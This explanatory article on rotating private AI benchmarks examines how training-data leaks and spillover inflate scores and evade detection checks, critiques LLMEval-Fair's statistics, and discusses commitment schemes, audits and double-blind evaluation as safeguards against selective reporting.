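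### How spillover hides a leak

Spillover also makes it harder to find leaks by comparing a model's scores on seen and unseen items. It raises both scores, so the difference shrinks while the total inflation grows:

inflation of the bank score = C × gain on seen items + (1 − C) × gain on unseen items

Here C is coverage. The table applies this to the results of Spiesberger and colleagues, who trained on half of each benchmark, so C is 50%. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

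| Training material | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half | Inflation | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 21.9 points | 21.3 points | 21.6 points | 0.6 points |
| MBPP, exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten | 8.7 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The ZebraLogic figures are less reliable because at least half of its test items were in Olmo 3's training data before the experiment, so the model had already trained on some of the "unseen" items.

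In a run with 250 seen and 250 unseen items, chance alone can produce a gap of about eight points between them, so only exact copies of MBPP would be detectable. The MuSR leak would raise the bank score by more than 21 points and still pass the check.

Even when the check detects a leak, it can underestimate how much the leak inflated the score. With exact copies of MBPP, an evaluator who assumed that the unseen half was clean would multiply the 14.2-point gap by the 50% coverage and estimate an inflation of 7.1 points. The actual inflation was 9.5 points, because the score on the unseen half had also risen by 2.4.

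### Exposed items and compromised items

In *Defining Item Compromise*, Zara (2006) considers exposure a poor guide to whether an item is still usable. On this view, an evaluator who finds no gap need not retire every item that has appeared in a run. A question can remain usable after hundreds of thousands of people have answered it, but one person who copies it and passes it on can spoil it at once. Zara calls an item compromised only if there is evidence that its statistics have changed, usually because it has become easier, and a reasonable case that distribution or overuse caused the change.

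Zara also distinguishes a compromised item from a compromised test. A few leaked items may have almost no effect on anyone's score, and the evaluator can then quietly replace them. If the leak has inflated scores, the results are in doubt. In the running example, a leak of 50 items that raised accuracy on them from 70% to 100% would add only 0.3 points to the bank score, provided there was no spillover.

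An item can also become easier without having leaked. Zara's example is a question about HIV, which the public knew much less about in 1983 than in 2006. With AI, this usually happens because newer models are more capable, so the evaluator has to look for items whose difficulty has fallen faster than that of comparable items.

### Looking for leaks in practice

Evaluators can use other companies' models to check whether the old items are easier than the new ones, provided those companies have seen neither set. Suppose the model under test scores 78% on items its provider has seen and 70% on new ones. If the other models average 73% and 70% on the same two sets, the old items are about three points easier. The remaining five points could come from a leak. Reference models that the evaluator runs on its own computers can serve the same purpose.

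To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference, the evaluator would need about 1,300 answers to old items and as many to new ones, even if the two sets were equally difficult. In the running example, that would take more than five runs. Combining results from several of the provider's models helps, if the evaluator accounts for the possibility that the models answered the same questions.

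Sorting items by how often the provider has seen them also helps. After 12 random runs, the provider has never seen about 28% of the bank, has seen 38% once, and 34% at least twice. A score that rises steadily with the number of exposures is more suspicious than one that is merely higher on old items. The pattern isn't proof, though, since one exposure may be enough for a developer that trains on everything it logs.

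Exam boards also look at response times and unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. An AI evaluator could check whether a model solves old items with much less written reasoning than new ones of equal difficulty. Zara warns that none of these statistics means much on its own, and recommends combining them with evidence that someone distributed the items. For an AI evaluation, that evidence could be a copy of a question in a public training set or a provider's admission that it kept its logs.

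Another common check is to rewrite the seen items and see whether the model does worse on the new wording. *CleanScore* started as such a check, and its later experiments show how much these checks can miss. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on leaked arithmetic questions, four times each. Compared with questions that hadn't leaked, accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 on rewrites the models had never seen. A rewrite check would detect only the six-point difference. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, accuracy rose slightly more on the rewrites than on the originals, so the difference would have had the wrong sign.

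They estimate that the check missed 76% of the average effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the share could differ for a commercial model. Still, a good score on rewritten questions is weak evidence that the originals haven't leaked.

Honest providers can miss leaks in a similar way. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's training data for examples that used different words but set the same task as a test question or revealed how to solve it. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single published filtering method removed more than 6.5% of these matches. A provider that tries to keep logged questions out of its training data could therefore still leave many paraphrases in. Even a question that has never appeared in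 a run may resemble something the model has trained on.

Some exam programs never give the same person an item twice, which Zara calls turning items off. Zara mentions a national exam that was collecting evidence that candidates used their first attempt to study the questions. An AI evaluator can similarly draw only items that the provider hasn't seen, which in the running example works for ten runs. This prevents a model from recalling the answer to an old item, but doesn't reduce spillover.

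To detect spillover, the evaluator needs a second test from outside the bank. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting another benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves by ten points on the rotating bank but not on the second test, the improvement may be specific to the bank. The second test must measure the same skill without sharing the bank's templates or style, so a different team should probably write it. It also has to stay private, because a provider that logs its questions can train on them too.

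## What does a large rotating benchmark look like, and can outsiders check it?

LLMEval-Fair, first called LLMEval-3, is one of the few rotating evaluations that have run for years and published detailed results. Researchers at Fudan University used it to test nearly 60 models over 30 months, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025.

### How LLMEval-Fair works

About two thirds of the original questions come from Chinese postgraduate entrance exams and the rest from undergraduate finals. The group paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to check and clean them. This left 78,009 originals, which a language model helped expand to 228,604 items. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a computer science question about the largest possible number of nodes in a certain tree, with four answers to choose from. The expansion turns it into four true-or-false items, one for each answer. Since three of the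 answers are wrong, a model that always replied "false" would be right on three of the four items.

Each run uses 1,000 items, about 100 from each of ten disciplines, and the stated minimum is three runs per model. The server sends the questions in a fixed order and records each one as allocated, pending or completed, so a participant can't pick easy questions, exceed its quota or answer twice. According to the group's website, LLMEval, questions go out one at a time and models from the same institution get different sets. These controls prevent bulk downloading, but a provider can still log the 1,000 questions it receives.

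GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marks every answer from 0 to 3. A correct answer with a reasonable explanation gets 3, and a wrong answer with a partly reasonable explanation gets 1. The absolute score is the total as a percentage of the 3,000 available marks.

### How much of the bank the runs exposed

One run uses 1,000 items, or 0.44% of the total. Almost all of them come from different originals, so the run draws on about 1.3% of the originals. If items were drawn uniformly, 150 runs would use about 48% of the items and draw on more than 80% of the originals. These figures are calculated from the published counts and don't appear in the paper. The actual number of runs was probably nearer 180, because 60 models with three runs of 1,000 questions each would account for the 180,000 data points the group reports.

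In practice, each run draws about 100 questions from every discipline regardless of its size, so questions from smaller disciplines are more likely to be drawn. After 150 runs, about 13% of the medical questions would have appeared, compared with 99% of the history questions and practically all the military ones.

Most providers see only the runs of their own models. The company that hosts the judge sees much more, because the marking prompt contains the question, the model's response and the correct answer. Although the server removes the answers from what it sends to the model under test, whoever runs GPT-4o for the evaluators receives every item they use, with its answer key. This doesn't mean that anyone trained on the items, but it undoes much of what rotation is supposed to achieve. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running an open-weight judge on its own computers, or by writing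 items that a simple program can mark.

### Did the scores stay stable?

Because models answer different questions, Zhang and colleagues also report a relative score. They divide a model's absolute score by the score of a reference model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, on the same questions, and multiply by 100. To test whether this gives stable results, they drew three sets of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000. The reference always scores 100, and the table shows the other four models they tested:

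| Model | First 1,000 | Second 1,000 | Third 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| o3-mini | 84.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 |

The order was the same every time, and Zhang and colleagues call the variance negligible. Its maximum is 1.68 in the main text and 1.63 in the appendix, a minor discrepancy. A bigger problem is that the appendix describes 1.63 as a fluctuation of less than two percent, although variance is in squared points and GPT-4o's scores ranged over 3.4 points.

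Keeping these four models and the reference in order was also easy, because their average scores are at least 2.6 points apart. On the full leaderboard, the models in second to eighth place are within two points of one another. A score near 90 from 1,000 questions has a standard error of up to 0.95 points, so two models with separate draws would have to differ by about 2.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test therefore provides little information about the order of those seven models. It also can't show how much scores vary with 2,000 or 4,000 questions, because it included only one draw of each size.

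The same noise weakens Zhang and colleagues' evidence that contamination distorts public rankings. They compared how six models ranked on LLMEval-Fair and on C-Eval, a public benchmark of Chinese exam questions. Four of the 15 pairs of models were reversed. In three of those four, the models were less than 1.5 points apart on LLMEval-Fair, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

### A relative score with a constant divisor

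As long as a reference model answers the same questions, dividing by its score corrects for an unusually hard subset about as well as adding back its whole shortfall.

On the published leaderboard, however, every relative score is the absolute score divided by 93.67 and multiplied by 100, so GPT-4o's 82.51 becomes 88.09. A constant divisor makes sense if every model answered the same 1,000 questions, but that would contradict the sampling rules. If the models answered different questions, dividing by a constant only changes the scale and doesn't correct for some models drawing easier questions than others.

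The leaderboard also appears to show one run per model instead of an average of three. For the four models in the table, its figures match the first draw to within 0.01 points. That draw gave each of them its lowest score, so the leaderboard doesn't show their best results. But the first draw may have overstated the performance of Doubao, the reference model. The group chose Doubao partly because it had the highest score, and a top score often includes some luck. If Doubao did slightly worse on later draws, every other model's relative score would rise, as it did for all four.

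Zhang and colleagues also justify choosing Doubao by noting that its variance over three draws was zero. But a model's score divided by itself is always 100%, so any reference model would have had zero variance.

### Could models recall the private items?

To look for contamination, the group blanked out part of each of 1,000 questions and gave six models three attempts to restore the missing text. The table shows how many completions succeeded. AGIEval is a public collection of questions from exams for people, in English and Chinese.

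| Model | AGIEval, English | AGIEval, Chinese | C-Eval | LLMEval-Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 248 | 224 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 153 | 136 | 80 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 66 | 105 | 117 | 76 |
| o3-mini | 58 | 74 | 45 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 86 | 62 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 77 | 72 | 36 |
| Average | 85 | 124 | 109 | 82 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks have leaked severely and that their own private bank resists contamination. The two Chinese public sets are the fairest comparison, since LLMEval-Fair is also in Chinese, and their averages are higher than the private bank's. But the English set's average is almost the same as the private bank's, and o3-mini completed more items from the private bank than from any public set.

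Claude Sonnet 4's count of 179 private items is hard to reconcile with the group's conclusion. The model may have seen some of the original exam papers, which students could have shared long before the group collected them. Or it may have filled the blanks from knowledge of the subject. If so, the test measures more than recall, so the high counts on public benchmarks are weaker evidence of leakage. Running the same test on newly written questions would show how many blanks a model can fill without having seen the text.

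### Drawing again until the score looks good

Outsiders could find these problems because the group published so many figures. They usually can't settle a dispute about a rotating evaluation by repeating a run, because they don't have the questions. Even the evaluator may be unable to repeat a run exactly if the provider has withdrawn the model or the judge. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk for the model by recording the exact version of each one they test.

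Secrecy also lets an evaluator cheat even when the questions and marking are fair. In the running example, an evaluator who favours a model could draw five subsets, run the model on each and publish only the best score. That would add about 2.3 points on average, because the best of five random draws is typically 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The best of 20 would add about 3.6 points. If the evaluator also published a rival's worst score out of five, two equally good models would appear about 4.5 points apart.

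A developer can do the same if it is allowed to test privately and withhold bad results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this on Chatbot Arena, where companies could submit several private variants of a model and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on the Arena's scale. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons against an otherwise equal rival. Real variants also differ in quality, so part of such a gain could be deserved, whereas any gain from redrawing the questions for one unchanged model is luck.

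Checking the score itself would rarely reveal that an evaluator had drawn five subsets and published the highest score. Suppose an auditor gives the model all 5,000 items, finds that the true score is 70%, and objects only if the published score falls outside the usual 95% range. The highest of five scores would fail that check only about 12% of the time. An average excess of 2.3 points would stand out across ten models with separate draws, but for a single result, checking how the evaluator chose the questions is more useful.

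### Committing to the draw in advance

Cryptography offers a way to do this without publishing the bank. A commitment is a short code computed from a message and a random number, and it works like a sealed envelope. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it needs. It must reveal nothing about the message, and nobody must be able to open it later to show a different message. An evaluator could use commitments as follows:

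1. The evaluator puts the bank in a fixed order and publishes a commitment to it.
2. They choose a secret random number, publish a commitment to that as well, and announce when the draw will take place.
3. At that moment, a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers on a schedule, publishes its next number.
4. A program combines the secret number and the beacon's number into a seed and draws the 500 items.
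5. After retiring the items, the evaluator opens the commitments so that anyone can repeat the draw.

Each number prevents a different kind of abuse. If the seed depended only on the secret number, an evaluator who already knew a model's answers could try thousands of seeds and commit to a favourable one. If the seed depended only on the beacon, anyone with the sampling code could recompute the draw, as with a seed based on the date. Step 5 must wait until every secret number is safe to reveal, so the check may come months after the score.

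*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme of this type that lets outsiders inspect a random part of a private benchmark. It uses drand, a beacon that publishes a number every three seconds. Servers run by independent operators record when a commitment arrives, fetch the beacon's number, compute the selection and sign a receipt. The servers have no access to the items that stay private.

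When random numbers are published frequently, evaluators can redraw in a new way. Unless something limits the number of commitments, an evaluator could make 20 in a minute and show only the receipt it likes. A public list of all commitments, or a single draw announced in advance, would prevent this. Even a perfect receipt proves only that the draw was random, not that the questions are good or the marks correct.

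The developer also has to commit to a model before seeing any test material. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process in which the provider receives the audit data before committing to its model, and so can fit the model to the data.

### Fixing the number of runs

A simpler rule is to announce the number of runs in advance and publish all of them. In the running example, the average of three independent runs has a standard error of 1.12 points, compared with 1.94 for a single run. Averaging also makes cheating less rewarding, since an evaluator who secretly repeated the set of three runs five times and kept the best average would gain about 1.3 points. However, three runs show the provider 27% of the bank instead of 10%.

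LLMEval-Fair's rule of at least three runs doesn't quite do this, because it doesn't specify when to stop. GPT-4o's relative score from the third draw would have been 91.5 instead of the 88.1 on the leaderboard, which would have put it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4's published 91.0.

Any such rule is weak because outsiders can't count the runs they aren't told about. An evaluator could dismiss bad runs as pilots or technical failures, and a developer could first test a model under another name. Logging every run when it starts, including those that fail, would make this harder, especially if an independent party kept the log.

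### Releasing retired items

Published items let outsiders check the quality of the questions and the answer key. For instance, Zhang and colleagues found that models level off at around 90%, and attribute this to fundamental limits in current architectures. Mistakes in the answer key or an overly strict judge could produce a similar ceiling, and outsiders need to read the items to tell whether they did.

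Outsiders can learn a lot from even a small release if its items are chosen at random. If 3% of the 5,000 items in the running example were faulty, a random 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sample that the evaluator picks by hand offers no such assurance, because the evaluator could leave out the faulty items. Retired items have a similar problem if the evaluator retires the bad ones first, then either publishes them as evidence of what the test used to contain or withholds them without saying so.

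The other objection is that released items become training material, which could also affect scores on unreleased items, especially those from the same source group.

The April 2026 version of LLMEval-Fair still calls the question bank proprietary, but its last section states that the group has released all of it. LLMEval's dataset page lists about 229,000 rows. Researchers can now examine the old results far more closely, but developers can also train new models on the whole bank, so drawing different questions for each run no longer keeps any of them hidden. For its later logic benchmark, LLMEval published 80% of the items and kept 20% private.

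### Letting someone else run the test

An outside auditor can inspect the bank, watch the draw and mark a sample of answers without publishing anything. Truong and colleagues cite NIST's tests of face recognition software as a precedent. NIST runs all vendors' programs on the same sequestered data, often keeps the data secret afterwards, and publishes detailed results. The researchers rate trust in these tests as high because NIST is a neutral government body. They worry more about private companies that both build a benchmark and test models on it, especially companies that also sell access or advice, because they might shape the test to favour paying clients. An auditor who depends on those clients for work would have a similar conflict.

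An audit also gives one more party access to the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system designed to hide the benchmark from the model's developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. It combines PySyft, software that controls which computations each party may run on the other's data, with hardware that encrypts the computer's memory. In its first live use, the system ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A second test used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

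If this works as intended, a run exposes nothing to the provider, and the evaluator has much less need to rotate. But both sides have to trust the hardware and the approved software, and the developer has to cooperate. The system also can't show whether the benchmark's questions are any good.

The scoring needs checking too. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports a pilot in which language-model judges changed some of their scores once the researchers lifted the blinding. It proposes recording blind commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, and opening them later. This would show that nobody had changed the recorded scores, but it would preserve biased or mistaken scores too.

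### Publishing the design

Publishing how the test works gives up the least secrecy. Truong and colleagues cite the SAT, whose owner keeps questions in current use secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An evaluator can publish the sampling method, the marking instructions and the procedure for comparing models.

The evaluator may not have followed the published rule. LLMEval-Fair's formula calls for dividing by the reference model's score on the same questions, and only the published scores reveal that the divisor was constant. The paper also names GPT-4o as the judge, while LLMEval's leaderboard page names GPT-4 Turbo. That may just be an outdated line on the website, but in the group's tests, agreement with human markers averaged about 0.90 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.50 for the two alternatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect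 agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Someone who repeated the evaluation with the wrong judge could get quite different scores even with the right questions.
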